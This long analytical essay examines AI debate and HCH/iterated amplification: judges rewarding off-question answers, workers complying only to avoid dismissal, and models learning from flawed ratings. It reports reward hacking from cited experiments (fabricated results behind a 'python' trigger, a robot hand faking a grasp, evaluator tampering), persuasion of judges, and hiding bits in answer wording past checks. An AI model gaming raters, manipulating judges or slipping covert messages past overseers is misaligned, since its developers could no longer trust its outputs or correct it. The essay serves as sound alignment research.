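In Collman's example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" One AI debater answers "4". The other ignores the question and describes a plan people could carry out immediately to make a global catastrophe less likely. It also argues convincingly that rewarding this reply would be best for the world by the judge's own values. The judge has been told to select the response that best answers the question, and knows that this is "4", but Collman thinks the judge may well pick the plan anyway.

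His general argument has four steps:

1. A judge who cares about consequences is always deciding, in effect, which choice would be best for the world.
2. When enough is at stake, this outweighs the instruction to pick the best answer.
3. Very capable debaters always have something valuable to offer, so enough is always at stake.
4. The most valuable thing they could offer usually has nothing to do with the question.

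If all four hold, the winning output will usually not answer the question.

The second debater could instead reply "4, and by the way" and then give the plan. But answers have a maximum length, so answering the question leaves less room for something more valuable. If the limit is k bits, the debaters are competing to find the k bits that would do the most good. The question then matters only where it saves space, such as by letting a debater write "4" instead of "2 + 2 = 4".

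The argument holds even if nobody deceives the judge, who could believe only true things, agree that 4 is the right answer, and still decide that the plan should win. Collman is more than 99% confident that this is an issue for perfect debaters and human judges who care about consequences. He is about 70% confident that he hasn't overlooked a trivial fix and that the problem can't safely be ignored.

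### How far each step holds

The judge hears the plan whichever debater wins. A commenter on Collman's post pointed out that the judge could pick "4" and then act on the plan, so the value of the information is not by itself a reason to break the rule. Collman replied that the reason to break it is the training signal. He compares the judge to someone in a burning building who has asked when to have lunch. One debater says there is a fire and the other recommends one o'clock. The judge rewards the warning because they want debaters to report fires in future.

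Whether a judge overrides the rule therefore depends on what a single judgment can achieve. Let V be the good a judge expects from rewarding the plan instead of the direct answer, and let c be the harm or wrong the judge sees in breaking the rule. The judge overrides the rule when V is greater than c, and p(x) is the share of judges who do so. If training uses 100,000 judgments, one reward changes the debaters only slightly, so V is small. One broken rule also does little damage to training, so the comparison hardly changes for a judge who thinks only about results. The comparison changes a great deal for a judge who has promised to follow the rules and thinks breaking a promise is wrong in itself, because that part of c doesn't shrink.

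The argument needs only some value of V that would be enough for most judges. It doesn't need them to care only about consequences, which few people do. The debating teams that Beth Barnes described are some evidence that appeals to a judge's conscience work on real people, but they don't show how much has to be at stake. Collman asked for ways to test his argument without assuming its conclusion. One option would be to tell judges that a charity will receive a donation if they pick the wrong answer, and to raise the amount until they do. That would give at least a rough estimate of c.

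Whether the judge breaks a rule depends on how the designers word it. The original standard of Irving and colleagues is the "most true, useful information". The plan arguably deserves to win by that standard, so a judge who picks it is following the rule. A project that wants its questions answered needs a rule that asks specifically for answers, and a conscientious judge may want to break that rule.

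The claim that enough is always at stake is easiest to accept for debaters with perfect knowledge. Collman is less sure that it holds for real debaters, who can only play as well as their knowledge and computing power allow. He expects trouble soon after a system becomes better than its users at deciding what they should ask next. From then on, it can often find something more useful than a direct answer, although the gain must outweigh any downside the judge sees in breaking the rules. He adds that narrow systems might avoid the problem for a long time.

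A user could respond by asking for the most useful thing the system can say in 500 words. The plan would then be a direct answer, so the judge would face no conflict. Collman considers a similar objection, that a judge can follow the rules today and get the valuable information later by asking a suitable question. He answers that waiting causes large losses. By his very rough estimate, the expansion of the universe puts about two stars per second permanently out of reach, and with them at least 10²⁰ potential lives. He estimates that the expected loss from the risk of human extinction is far higher, at perhaps ten million stars for every second wasted.

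Only a judge who gives great weight to people who might one day live in distant galaxies will find these numbers persuasive. If haste made a bad decision slightly more likely, even that judge would lose little by taking a day to ask properly, and Collman says that incautious haste isn't justified. But caution doesn't clearly favour the direct answer either. Collman points out that the plan could make the debate rules safer or be a more careful way to reduce the risk of extinction, and in that case it is hard to argue that "4" is the more cautious choice.

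The last step, that the most valuable output has nothing to do with the question, is convincing for sums but less so for serious questions. An official who asks whether to evacuate a city before a flood has probably asked one of the most important questions they could ask. Collman allows for something like this. Overrides might damage training, and a judge could limit the damage by favouring the direct answer with some probability that depends on the case. A debater could even argue that only important questions need to provide the training signal for direct answers, so the judge can safely ignore a trivial one. The system would then probably answer some questions and not others, and the debaters would influence which ones it answers.

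Collman expects the change to be gradual. Debaters would first clarify the question, then adjust or generalise it, then append other material, and only later drop it. Designers then lose an important means of control, because the output depends on the state of the world and no longer on what they ask. They can't get more training data on a topic by asking about it, or protect themselves by asking only questions on which they expect honest answers to win. Debaters can also search a much wider range of replies for one that exploits the judge's biases, such as a weakness for radical plans to save the world.

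### When the judge is right to ignore the question

The same commenter argued that the problem might not exist in the form Collman described. If rewarding the plan would be bad and people can know this, a rational judge would know it too and would pick "4". If the judge picks the plan anyway, either a debater manipulated them or they reasoned badly. So either ignoring the question does no harm, or the trouble comes from manipulation, which was already a known problem.

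Collman largely accepted this. He had not assumed that judges are rational, and he expects perfect debaters to exploit the inconsistencies every human has. He replied that because judges are sometimes right to ignore the question, a judge who has been manipulated into ignoring it can appear to be doing so for good reason.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much cover this could provide. Suppose designers think there is a 1% chance that their debaters are manipulative, and that manipulative debaters would ignore 90% of questions. If well-behaved debaters ignore only one question in a thousand, a single ignored question should raise their estimate from 1% to about 90%. If well-behaved debaters ignore half of all questions, it should raise the estimate only to about 1.8%, even though manipulative debaters behave the same way in both cases.

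This answer is sound, but it makes the claim more modest. On this account, the main danger is manipulation, and ignored questions make manipulation harder to detect. Ignored questions also matter to anyone who wants a reliable question-answerer, even if the system is entirely benevolent.

The commenter asked why judges who know the practice is bad in general couldn't refuse. Collman replied that judges may still believe, perhaps wrongly, that the case in front of them is an exception. People can't bind themselves in advance, since they can break a promise. A second layer of oversight would not solve the problem, because debaters would look for exceptions that persuade the overseers as well as the judge.

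Another commenter asked what happens after training, when a judgment can no longer affect later answers. If the training signal was the only convincing reason to ignore questions, Collman would expect capable debaters to start answering them again. Designers who examined only the finished system might then see no sign of what had happened in training.

### Remedies in debate

One remedy is to discard every output that a person judges and use the person's decision only as training data. Users see only outputs picked by an AI judge trained to predict human decisions. A human judge then can't do any good by choosing which output gets published, but can still reward the plan to encourage more plans like it, which was the main reason for picking it. Removing that reason would mean ignoring the human judge's decisions altogether, so they could no longer be used for training.

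A project could instead look for judges who follow rules whatever the consequences. Collman calls his imaginary candidate "Kant 2.0" and sees two drawbacks. A debater might talk the judge out of their principles. If not, the judge would approve correct answers that are dangerous to publish, such as accurate instructions for making a weapon. A second judge who cares about consequences could filter those answers out. Collman still doubts that anyone would always follow the rules, and thinks that if such a person existed, we wouldn't want a system based on their values.

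Collman may be too pessimistic about this. Court interpreters translate statements they believe to be false, even though they wouldn't let a building burn. They keep to their role partly because they trust somebody else in the room to deal with the falsehood. A debate judge who could pass an urgent plan to a supervisor and still mark "4" as the winner would have a similar reason to keep to the rules. The judge might still want to send a training signal, but overriding the rules would be less urgent, so choosing better judges could delay the problem. Collman agrees that the choice of judges makes a big difference to when it appears.

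Restricting the format of answers has a clearer effect. An answer that can only be "yes" or "no" has no room for a plan. A judge could in theory still choose the wrong one for the sake of its consequences, but Collman thinks this format removes the problem in practice. Experiments that offer people only two answers, as in the work of Recchia and colleagues, are therefore unlikely to show how often people would ignore an open question. The restriction also makes the system much less useful. Twenty yes-or-no answers can at best pick out one possibility among about a million, and somebody has to think of the right questions. Sometimes the only safe reply is that the question rests on a mistake, which neither "yes" nor "no" can express.

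Another suggestion is to add a third agent whose only job is to remind the judge of the rules. Somebody would have to train this advocate, probably using human judgments, so the original difficulty returns. The debaters would also foresee any reliably persuasive case for following the rules, and would answer the question from the start. If they ignore the question, they expect the case to fail more often than not. Collman supposes that an advocate might still succeed 30% of the time. The debater with the plan would then win 70% of its debates against an opponent who answers directly, so training would continue to favour plans.

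Judges can also assess each step of a debate separately. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Abram Demski (2020) asked what instructions judges should receive, and Christiano proposed rules that depend on the time remaining. The judge makes a best guess when no time is left. If time remains and neither debater has challenged the other, the judge answers as if each could have defended every statement in a slightly shorter debate. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes a format in which the judge scores each new contribution assuming that nobody will defeat it. A debater gains one point for apparently defeating the previous argument, and the opponent loses two.

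Formats like these limit how much of the case for an override the judge sees at once. Suppose the judge sees the line "Following the rules here would be a disaster", and the local instruction is to assume that such lines are true and carry on. Collman expects the judge will probably carry on, because the reasons behind the line are elsewhere in the debate. He is wary of relying on this, and won't claim that a superintelligence couldn't persuade a well-trained judge in 1,000 characters.

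When a question is open-ended, it can also be unclear what counts as part of the task. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* gives an example in which someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they have found. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other points out that a pet would make it harder to find a new apartment, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work. The doughnuts are a good answer, but arguably it would also be a good answer to suggest giving the money to a charity that prevents pandemics, and then to list ten reasons why pandemics matter more than anything else the person might ask about. A judge who sees one contribution at a time would struggle to tell when the debate stopped being about the question.

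Judging by steps doesn't stop debaters from changing the subject either. At every step they can support their earlier claims or add something new that the judge will value. Collman expects perfect debaters to justify each claim only until the judge would value a new claim more than another sentence of justification. The transcript would then contain many valuable ideas with little support. That might be fine for ideas that people can test easily and safely, but debaters would have little reason to check whether a test that looks safe is actually safe.

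Collman concluded that getting reliable answers from highly capable debaters seems to require a non-human judge, which he didn't know how to build. The judge would have to use debate to serve human values within limits, without applying those values afresh to every decision.

### From the debate judge to H

HCH has no debaters competing for a vote, so H doesn't face opponents who have trained against people like H. But H can call on an enormous tree of helpers, and could use them for something better than answering the question. Collman thought the case against HCH was less clear-cut than the one against debate. He raised the case against HCH in 2021 in Christiano's *AMA*, a two-day "ask me anything" session. He was the critic mentioned earlier whose question led Christiano to compare H with a supervised team of contractors.

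Collman worried that every H will value some things more than completing the assigned task. When the two conflict, we should expect H to write whatever best serves those values, which may have nothing to do with the question. A commenter in a later discussion of HCH gave an extreme case in which H is asked "What is the capital of France?" and knows that answering "42" will save the world, while any other answer will doom it. A decent person would answer "42", and so would HCH if it faithfully reproduces what a decent person would do.

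The same commenter offered a more ordinary case. Suppose a good answer to the user's question would improve the world by some amount, and an answer to the best question the tree can think of would improve it a thousand times as much. Someone who shares the user's values might feel obliged to send that second answer instead. The fact that H would never do this today isn't very reassuring, because the same values lead to different actions when so much more is possible. For the same reason, it is hard to predict what a person would do with a trillion dollars from what they do without it.

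Christiano replied that he mostly didn't think this was a major issue, partly because of the supervision already described. People would notice if a model's outputs offered them money or tried to extort them, not least because it would make the job stressful. The project could then flag the model and coach its staff. Collman answered that he was thinking more of persuasion than extortion. Unlike someone who has been threatened, someone who has been persuaded thinks nothing is wrong and so has no reason to report it. A supervisor who reads the same argument may also be persuaded.

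Christiano also said that his proposals don't rely on people's behaviour carrying over to unfamiliar questions, because the project collects human data on the questions that matter. An override would then appear in the data, where designers can see and discuss it. This is a good reply for any question in the data. Collman thought it would be hard to guarantee that nothing important is missing, since a question asked after deployment may reveal how much money or power the asker has.

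Christiano next argued that H makes few value judgments, because most of them come out of the process that H helps to build. The copy who looks up the price of a tram line, for example, seems to make none. Collman responded that every free-text reply involves an implicit value judgment, because H could always have written something else. Both seem right. The copy asked about the tram line could write about pandemics instead, but they can't tell from a question about one price in another city what is at stake or who will read the reply. Showing people only small pieces of a problem therefore gives them less reason to set the task aside, but it also makes misreadings more likely.

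Christiano saw a large gap between people making systematic errors and a tree doing harm on purpose. Most mistakes don't combine into a plan. If workers tend to prefer long answers, for example, the tree becomes wordy without pursuing any goal. His main concern was that a model's heavily optimised outputs might lead H to behave malignly. He thought any human would find such outputs hard to handle, so the outcome would depend less on H's motives than on H's competence.

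This is convincing for most errors, but deliberate overrides may be an exception, since people who share a purpose can work toward it without communicating. One critic of HCH describes a case in which a copy far down the tree drops its task and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. The H above finds this compelling and passes it on. The messages that get furthest up the tree are the ones people like to repeat, whether or not they are true.

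In the earlier tree of 11 billion calls, if one H in a million writes an urgent message of this kind, there will be about 11,000 such messages. If each reader passes one up half the time, and the messages don't interfere with each other, about a dozen will reach the final answer. If readers pass them up only a tenth of the time, almost none will. People feel they ought to pass on a moral emergency, so the higher rate is plausible. Supervisors could lower the rate with a simple rule, such as sending all urgent messages to a separate team.

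### People who comply only to keep the job

In the same session, Collman argued that H can be a problem even when H always does as asked. Part of H might want to use the tree to send the world something more beneficial than a direct answer, but answer directly anyway to avoid being thrown off the project. Collman called this part of H deceptively aligned, a term that usually describes an AI system that behaves well in training because it has other goals and wants to avoid correction until it can pursue them. He thought it unsafe to train a model on a process that is partly deceptive.

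Collman's description is too broad for employees in general. Many people would rather be doing something else and do their job because they are paid to. An H who tells the manager that the project should be working on pandemics, and then answers the question about trams, deceives nobody. The description fits better when H hides the wish and is waiting for a chance to act on it. Collman's argument still shows why a failure rate of zero is not enough for the designers, since an H who complies out of conviction and one who complies out of fear of dismissal can leave identical records. Collman said he was too confused to do much beyond "handwaving" at this stage, and that the worry might disappear under closer scrutiny.

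### Whether imitation can produce a meek assistant

A doctoral student in philosophy who had reviewed iterated amplification accepted that HCH might work on badly chosen questions and saw no harm in it. In the student's view, the method is meant to build a first research assistant that helps people with later safety research. This assistant can be "meek", meaning that it works on whatever its users ask, even when they ought to ask something else. People then use it to design a better system that can deal with poor requests.

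The commenter with the "42" example did not object to a meek assistant, but had seen no argument that the method would produce one. The usual argument for safety is that the model starts out aligned because it imitates a human. But a meek model would have to differ from the human whenever the human would put the task aside. The argument would then have to continue "although it sometimes doesn't imitate the human, it is still aligned because", and the commenter did not know how to finish that sentence.

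The objection exposes a real gap, but people can be meek. Translators and archivists spend their careers working on other people's questions, and a model could imitate them as they are at work. If H answers faithfully on every question that the project records, the model imitates faithful answers and there is no contradiction. But the student's position lacks evidence that people stay meek when the task could change the world. The commenter suggested that H's reasons to depart from the task might change suddenly. If the tree's job is to supply the information that completes a powerful AI system, H could go from having no reason to depart to having an obvious one just as the project reaches its goal.

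Designers also don't want perfect obedience. A worker who realises that the answer would help someone poison a reservoir should refuse, whatever the manual requires. As the commenter noted, there are clearly cases when a person should overrule any fixed set of rules. A project that selected only people who never override the rules would remove this protection.

Another approach is to check people's answers rather than try to change their motives. Software could reject any reply that doesn't address the question, such as "42" when the question asks for the capital of France. The commenter thought this would miss the point, because an H who believes that only "42" can save the world will try to convey it by whatever means remain. The check makes many ways of abandoning the task useless, so H will stick to the task more often, but it doesn't change what H wants.

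How much could get past such a check depends partly on who reads the answer. If there are eight acceptable ways to say that the capital of France is Paris, the choice of wording can carry three bits. Two such answers can encode any number from 0 to 63. But a code is useless unless the reader knows to look for it. The person who asked about France probably doesn't, but another copy of H might, because it would have thought of the same code. A check on answers is therefore more reliable at the top of the tree, where the output goes to users, than between one H and another.

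The student's review also suggested giving people a fixed reply to use on some subjects, including politics, saying that they cannot safely answer. This was meant to keep dangerous ideas out of the tree, but it would also give an H who objects to a task an honest way to decline it. Managers could count these refusals and ask about the reasons, which they can't do when an objection is hidden in the wording of an answer. The fixed reply would not satisfy an H who wants to send "42". Wei Dai also pointed out in the same discussion that a tree that declines political questions can't help with moral and social progress.

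## What a model learns when people sometimes disobey

Developers train the model on answers and ratings from the people in the tree, but users receive the model's answers rather than theirs. Depending on how developers train and run the model, it can repeat people's occasional lapses about as often as they do, avoid them, or make them consistently.

Suppose 1% of people disobey the instruction on one question and 60% disobey it on another. Everyone who disobeys on a given question gives the same answer, and raters prefer that answer as often as other people write it. A rating is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection.

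| What the model learns to do | 1% of people disobey | 60% of people disobey |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the spread of human answers | Disobeys 1% of the time | Disobeys 60% of the time |
| Give the most likely human answer | Never disobeys | Always disobeys |
| Maximise the average rating | Obeys, because obedience scores 0.99 and disobedience 0.01 | Disobeys, because obedience scores 0.4 and disobedience 0.6 |

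A model that gives the most likely answer is in effect taking a vote among everyone in the training data, which has the same weakness as a vote among people in the tree. In the earlier example, 60% of people disobey on one question in 600. A model that gives the most likely answer always disobeys on that question, so it disobeys 0.17% of the time overall, compared with 0.1% for a model that reproduces the spread of answers.

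### Copying people or giving their most likely answer

The same language model can do either. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks one. At temperature 1, it picks each word with its assigned probability, while at temperature 0, it always picks the most probable word.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, measured the difference using simulated experts. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs about fictional people and places. Each expert knew some of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the others. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

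The model did so much better than the experts because their errors were scattered. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 believed many different falsehoods. *Transcendence* (2024) proves a similar result for data from one person. If an expert sometimes picks an answer completely at random and is otherwise correct, a model trained on that expert's answers does better than the expert at a low enough temperature. This holds for any rate of random picking below 100%.

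Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, but a model can still learn the right answers if people who know a subject write about it more than those who don't. A project could encourage this by letting people skip questions whose instructions they find unclear. That might reduce misreadings, but it would do little about deliberate overrides, because people who override an instruction understand it and may be eager to answer.

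Image classifiers showed a similar tolerance for random errors years earlier. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one. A network trained on the mixture still recognised 91% of new digits. About ten of the 100 random labels were right by chance, so roughly 11 of every 101 labels were correct, while each wrong digit had about ten. With plenty of data, that small difference was enough for the network to learn the correct digits.

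The researchers also made the errors favour particular wrong digits. Accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one, and the researchers never made a wrong label more common than that. Errors could depend on which digit an image showed, but not on the individual image, so no image was especially likely to mislead people. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the questions on which most people in HCH would disobey.

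Good free-text answers may be worded differently, which causes the same problem here as it does for voting. If 95 out of 100 people answer properly, each in different words, and the other five all write "I don't know", the most likely complete reply is "I don't know". A model that picks one word at a time may avoid this mistake, but developers can't assume that temperature 0 will produce the answer most people meant.

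Copying people also introduces new errors. Some researchers argue that a model that imitates people should be at least as safe as the people it imitates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, replied that real imitations are imperfect and would become dangerous if they had to do the vast amount of work that schemes like HCH require. Voting might remove random copying errors, but it can't remove an error that training has built into the model, because every copy of the model has it.

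### Training on ratings

In training by reward, the model tries various answers, receives a score for each and shifts towards those that score well, so it doesn't have to reproduce what people write. Suppose raters mean to give good answers 1 and bad answers 0, but reverse 1% of their ratings at random. Good answers then average 0.99 and bad ones 0.01. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.98, but good answers still score higher on average.

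Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. When errors are random, they multiply the gap between good and bad answers by

J = 1 − (share of bad answers accepted) − (share of good answers rejected).

If raters reverse 60% of their ratings, J is −0.2, so bad answers score higher than good ones on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this prediction on programming tasks with artificial errors. Models improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative. In that analysis, random errors mainly slowed learning as long as J stayed positive. Gupta and Joshi add that such errors can lower the final accuracy if the training budget is fixed.

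Christiano remarks that an overseer who fails 1% of the time changes the reward by only 0.01, so a model should still avoid highly undesirable actions. This holds even if the failing overseers give the worst possible ratings. If ratings run from 0 to 1, an answer that deserves 1 still gets at least 0.99 on average, and an answer that deserves 0 gets at most 0.01.

The protection is weaker for answers that are only slightly worse. If overseers fail 1% of the time, they can reverse the order of two answers that deserve scores less than about 0.01 apart. Suppose a plan has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a disaster, and a disaster scores 0. The risk lowers the plan's average score by 0.002, so the overseers' failures could hide it. Giving disasters a score of −1,000 would not necessarily help, because a failing overseer could then shift the rating by about 1,000.

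Christiano's remark also assumes that the failure rate is 1% for every answer the model might try, but the rate would be far higher for answers containing one of the phrasings mentioned earlier that make people approve whatever they read. Christiano himself noted that real training may not find the best-scoring behaviour precisely, so some chance of a bad decision may remain, and amplification could increase it.

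Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with errors a model can exploit. They trained two language models on arithmetic problems such as "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756". A program marked the answers in place of the rater, so the researchers could control the marking errors. With correct marking, the models improved from about 20% accuracy to about 90%. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy.

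The results changed when the program approved any answer containing a certain word, even if the answer was wrong. When the word was "Certainly", the model started its answers with it and mostly kept doing the arithmetic properly, but its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model wrote something like computer code and then made up the result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with correct marking.

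Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting answers that were close to correct, either on both sides of the true value or on only one. Although the one-sided rule accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, it led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate. A project that measures before training how often its raters fail could similarly miss the failures that training will encourage.

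Wrongly rejecting good answers was less harmful. In an extreme test, the program rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, while the other inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Raters who are too strict in a consistent way may therefore make a model behave oddly, but they don't reward wrong answers.

Using a correct marker on one step in ten mostly restored accuracy in cases where the model would otherwise have stopped improving. In cases where accuracy would have collapsed, the researchers needed the correct marker on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. Similarly, a model in HCH could give good answers to the questions Alice checks while still using phrases that make Bob stop checking.

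A trick can be worth learning even if it fails on most raters. If a model can answer only 20% of questions correctly, a trick that wins approval 30% of the time earns more reward than an honest attempt. Gupta and Joshi report that models tampered with their evaluators most readily when they had few legitimate ways to earn reward. But models don't find or learn every trick that would increase their reward. In the arithmetic experiments, a false reward that was triggered only half the time did not come to dominate the model's behavior.

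### Which errors a model can pick up

So far, the calculations have treated each question separately, but a model has to generalise to questions outside its training data. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the reward for every answer to 40% of the questions, as if every rater had disobeyed on those questions. Even so, the model Qwen2.5-7B improved from 5% to 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct.

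The likely reason is that nothing distinguished the questions with reversed rewards from the others, so the model could learn only what was rewarded on average, which was answering correctly. The result may overstate this tolerance. A related Qwen model improved by 21 points on the same test when its rewards were random, possibly because it had seen the questions before. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of questions.

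A model can follow instructions even on some questions where most people don't. Suppose everyone disobeys on 100 of the 10,000 questions in a training set, so the failure rate ε is 1% whichever questions they are. If those 100 have nothing recognisable in common, a model that doesn't memorise them will give disobedience a 1% chance on any new question, and its most likely answer will obey. If they are the only questions that mention an epidemic, the model can easily learn to disobey when a question mentions one.

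Li and Cai (2026) make a similar point mathematically in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. When a student model learns from several supervisors' flawed labels, it inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error can be 3 or 6, depending on whether the supervisors' largest errors fit patterns it can learn. The mathematics covers only students whose predictions are a linear function of the labels, so it can guide expectations about large language models but doesn't prove how they behave.

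Their work also shows why comparing workers can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose three workers estimate the cost of a tram line at 90, 100 and 110 million. Their errors cancel out if the true cost is 100 million, but all three are too low if it is 130 million. The estimates differ by the same amounts in both cases, so even unlimited further estimates from the same workers wouldn't settle which cost is true. The project needs some answers that are known to be correct. In HCH, Alice would have to check some questions herself, including the kinds on which she suspects workers depart from the manual in the same way.

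A student does not always inherit its teacher's systematic errors. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that, in a simple mathematical model, a student can improve on its teacher even when consistent bias causes most of the teacher's error, and even when the teacher has stopped improving with more data. This result concerns teachers limited by their learning method. A person who deliberately sets the task aside makes a different kind of error, which a capable model may learn easily.

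In the best-known experiments on students that are more capable than their supervisors, OpenAI researchers trained large language models on labels written by smaller ones (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023). They compared the small model's accuracy with that of a large model trained on correct labels, then measured how much of the gap the student closed. On standard language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half of it. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to learning from raters, students usually closed only about 10%.

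The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the flawed labels more closely. Larger students agreed with the supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones. But mistakes that were easier to imitate led to worse results, so the benefit of a larger student depends on the kind of mistake. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students still do worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels can disrupt training entirely when the questions change.

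The OpenAI researchers reduced the copying by rewarding students for being confident in their own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap closed on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It works when the student already knows what the supervisor doesn't. In HCH, a model that learns to overrule its labels may also overrule people who are correctly following a strange instruction, which would cause Alice the same difficulty as a Bob who improves on her manual.

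### Many people replaced by one model

Distillation can also make failures less independent, because a project that could have given a question to 11 people with different habits instead gives it to 11 copies of one model. This conclusion comes from reasoning about the method. The amplification experiments by Christiano and colleagues couldn't test it because they used a program as H.

If the model reproduces the spread of human answers, its copies will disagree about as often as people do, and voting will help as much as before. If it always gives the most likely answer, all 11 copies will return the same one, so voting will change nothing. Voting also can't correct a mistake that training has built into the model, because every copy shares it.

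Distillation also makes careless workers harder to find. A model trained on everyone's answers blends a careless worker's habits with the rest, so a manager no longer has separate workers to compare.

Using models from different companies might restore some independence, but their errors also overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had been guessing. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of the agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would agree on a correct answer that was marked wrong.

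Shared errors also distort checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. A project that replaced both Bob and his supervisor with similar models would face the same problem.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to predict the answers to 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If forecasters are equally accurate and their errors average zero, averaging three forecasts reduces the average squared error by about 15% at a correlation of 0.77 and about 53% at 0.2. Similarly, Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges were worth about two independent votes.

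These studies measured wrong answers rather than disobedience, and the models in them had not learned from a common group of HCH workers. Their results are still evidence against assuming that three models give independent answers. Training the models on the same record of human answers would add another cause of shared failures.

Copies of a model also make random errors, which voting can reduce. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions many times and divided their errors into two parts:

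error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. If an obedient answer scores 0 and a disobedient one scores 1, a model that disobeys with probability p has a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), which add up to a mean squared error of p. When p is 1%, variance makes up 99% of this error, and averaging many answers removes nearly all of the error. When p is 60%, variance makes up only 40%, and averaging still leaves an error of 0.36.

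Hägele and colleagues found that a larger share of models' errors came from variance when the models reasoned longer. In one test, averaging several answers from the model o4-mini reduced variance, as expected, and left bias unchanged. HCH can average answers more easily than a robot can average actions, because it can get another answer before anyone acts on the first, while a robot's actions may be hard to undo.

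Hägele and colleagues believed that the training objectives for their tasks were essentially correct, so their results don't show that capable models will mostly fail at random whatever their training. They worry that with a badly specified objective, bias would dominate as models become more capable. An example is training a model to match ratings that most people get wrong in the same way. A better learner would then make fewer random mistakes and reproduce the shared one more consistently.

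Repeated rounds of training could strengthen an error that most copies share. In iterated amplification, X learns from teams made up mostly of earlier copies of X. Gupta and Joshi review a simpler method that rewards a model for matching the majority of its own answers. This can help on small sets of questions, but in one longer run the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising. Amplification might avoid this because H splits up the question, which can make the team more accurate than any one copy.

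A few correct answers from outside can also stabilise training. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, correct labels for 20% of problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random. This is encouraging for a project that can't check everything, but the project would need to know which problems to check.

### Whether tolerance of wrong labels is reassuring

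Some people take the digit experiments as evidence that flawed human ratings are not a serious danger. They argue that if a network can learn from data in which randomly labelled examples outnumber correct ones 20 to one, some bad ratings should make an AI system at most slightly worse.

Yudkowsky argues that human errors differ from random labels because they are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". A model that predicts human ratings well will therefore predict the errors too, and a system that maximises those ratings will seek out cases that people get wrong. In 2017, for example, researchers used people's judgments to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. It learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball.

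A defender of current methods replied that the robot had learned from scratch, while a language model first learns from a vast amount of human writing. Developers then adjust it only slightly, and can stop before it fits the ratings too closely. On this view, Yudkowsky's argument applies to a perfect learner, and experiments must determine how much real models exploit human errors. The critics answered that reading so much human writing should make human mistakes easier for a model to predict.

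Both sides cite the digit experiments. A critic noted that the right label was always at least as common as any wrong one, so Yudkowsky's argument would predict these results. A defender replied that labeling many ones as sevens, but fewer than half, is also a regular and easily described error, yet it did little harm. The critic attributed this to the classifier outputting only its most likely label, which hides errors that a minority of people make. This explanation fits the digit results well, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy on harder images fell gradually as random labels were added. A shortage of correct data might explain that.

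They also disagreed about OpenAI's experiments. The critic estimated from the published graphs that a typical student answered about 34% of questions wrong, and that it gave the same wrong answer as its supervisor on 28% of all questions. He concluded that copied errors were the main obstacle to better performance. Another participant objected that two models trained on correct labels would also share many mistakes, because some questions are hard for both. The 28% is therefore an upper limit on how often the student copied an error, and the defender could still point out that larger students copied less.

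Someone else objected that average accuracy is the wrong measure when one failure could be a disaster. Getting 90% of digits right is impressive, but a system that gets 99.99% of 100,000 important decisions right still makes about ten mistakes. If emergencies make up one question in 10,000, a model could mishandle all of them and still score 99.99%.

One reply was that an advanced system might review its own decisions and correct any that were out of character. This could catch a random lapse, but it is less likely to catch a departure that the model learned as a rule, such as setting the task aside when many lives are at stake, because that decision would be consistent with everything else it had learned.

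## Whether small failures in training become large ones when the stakes rise

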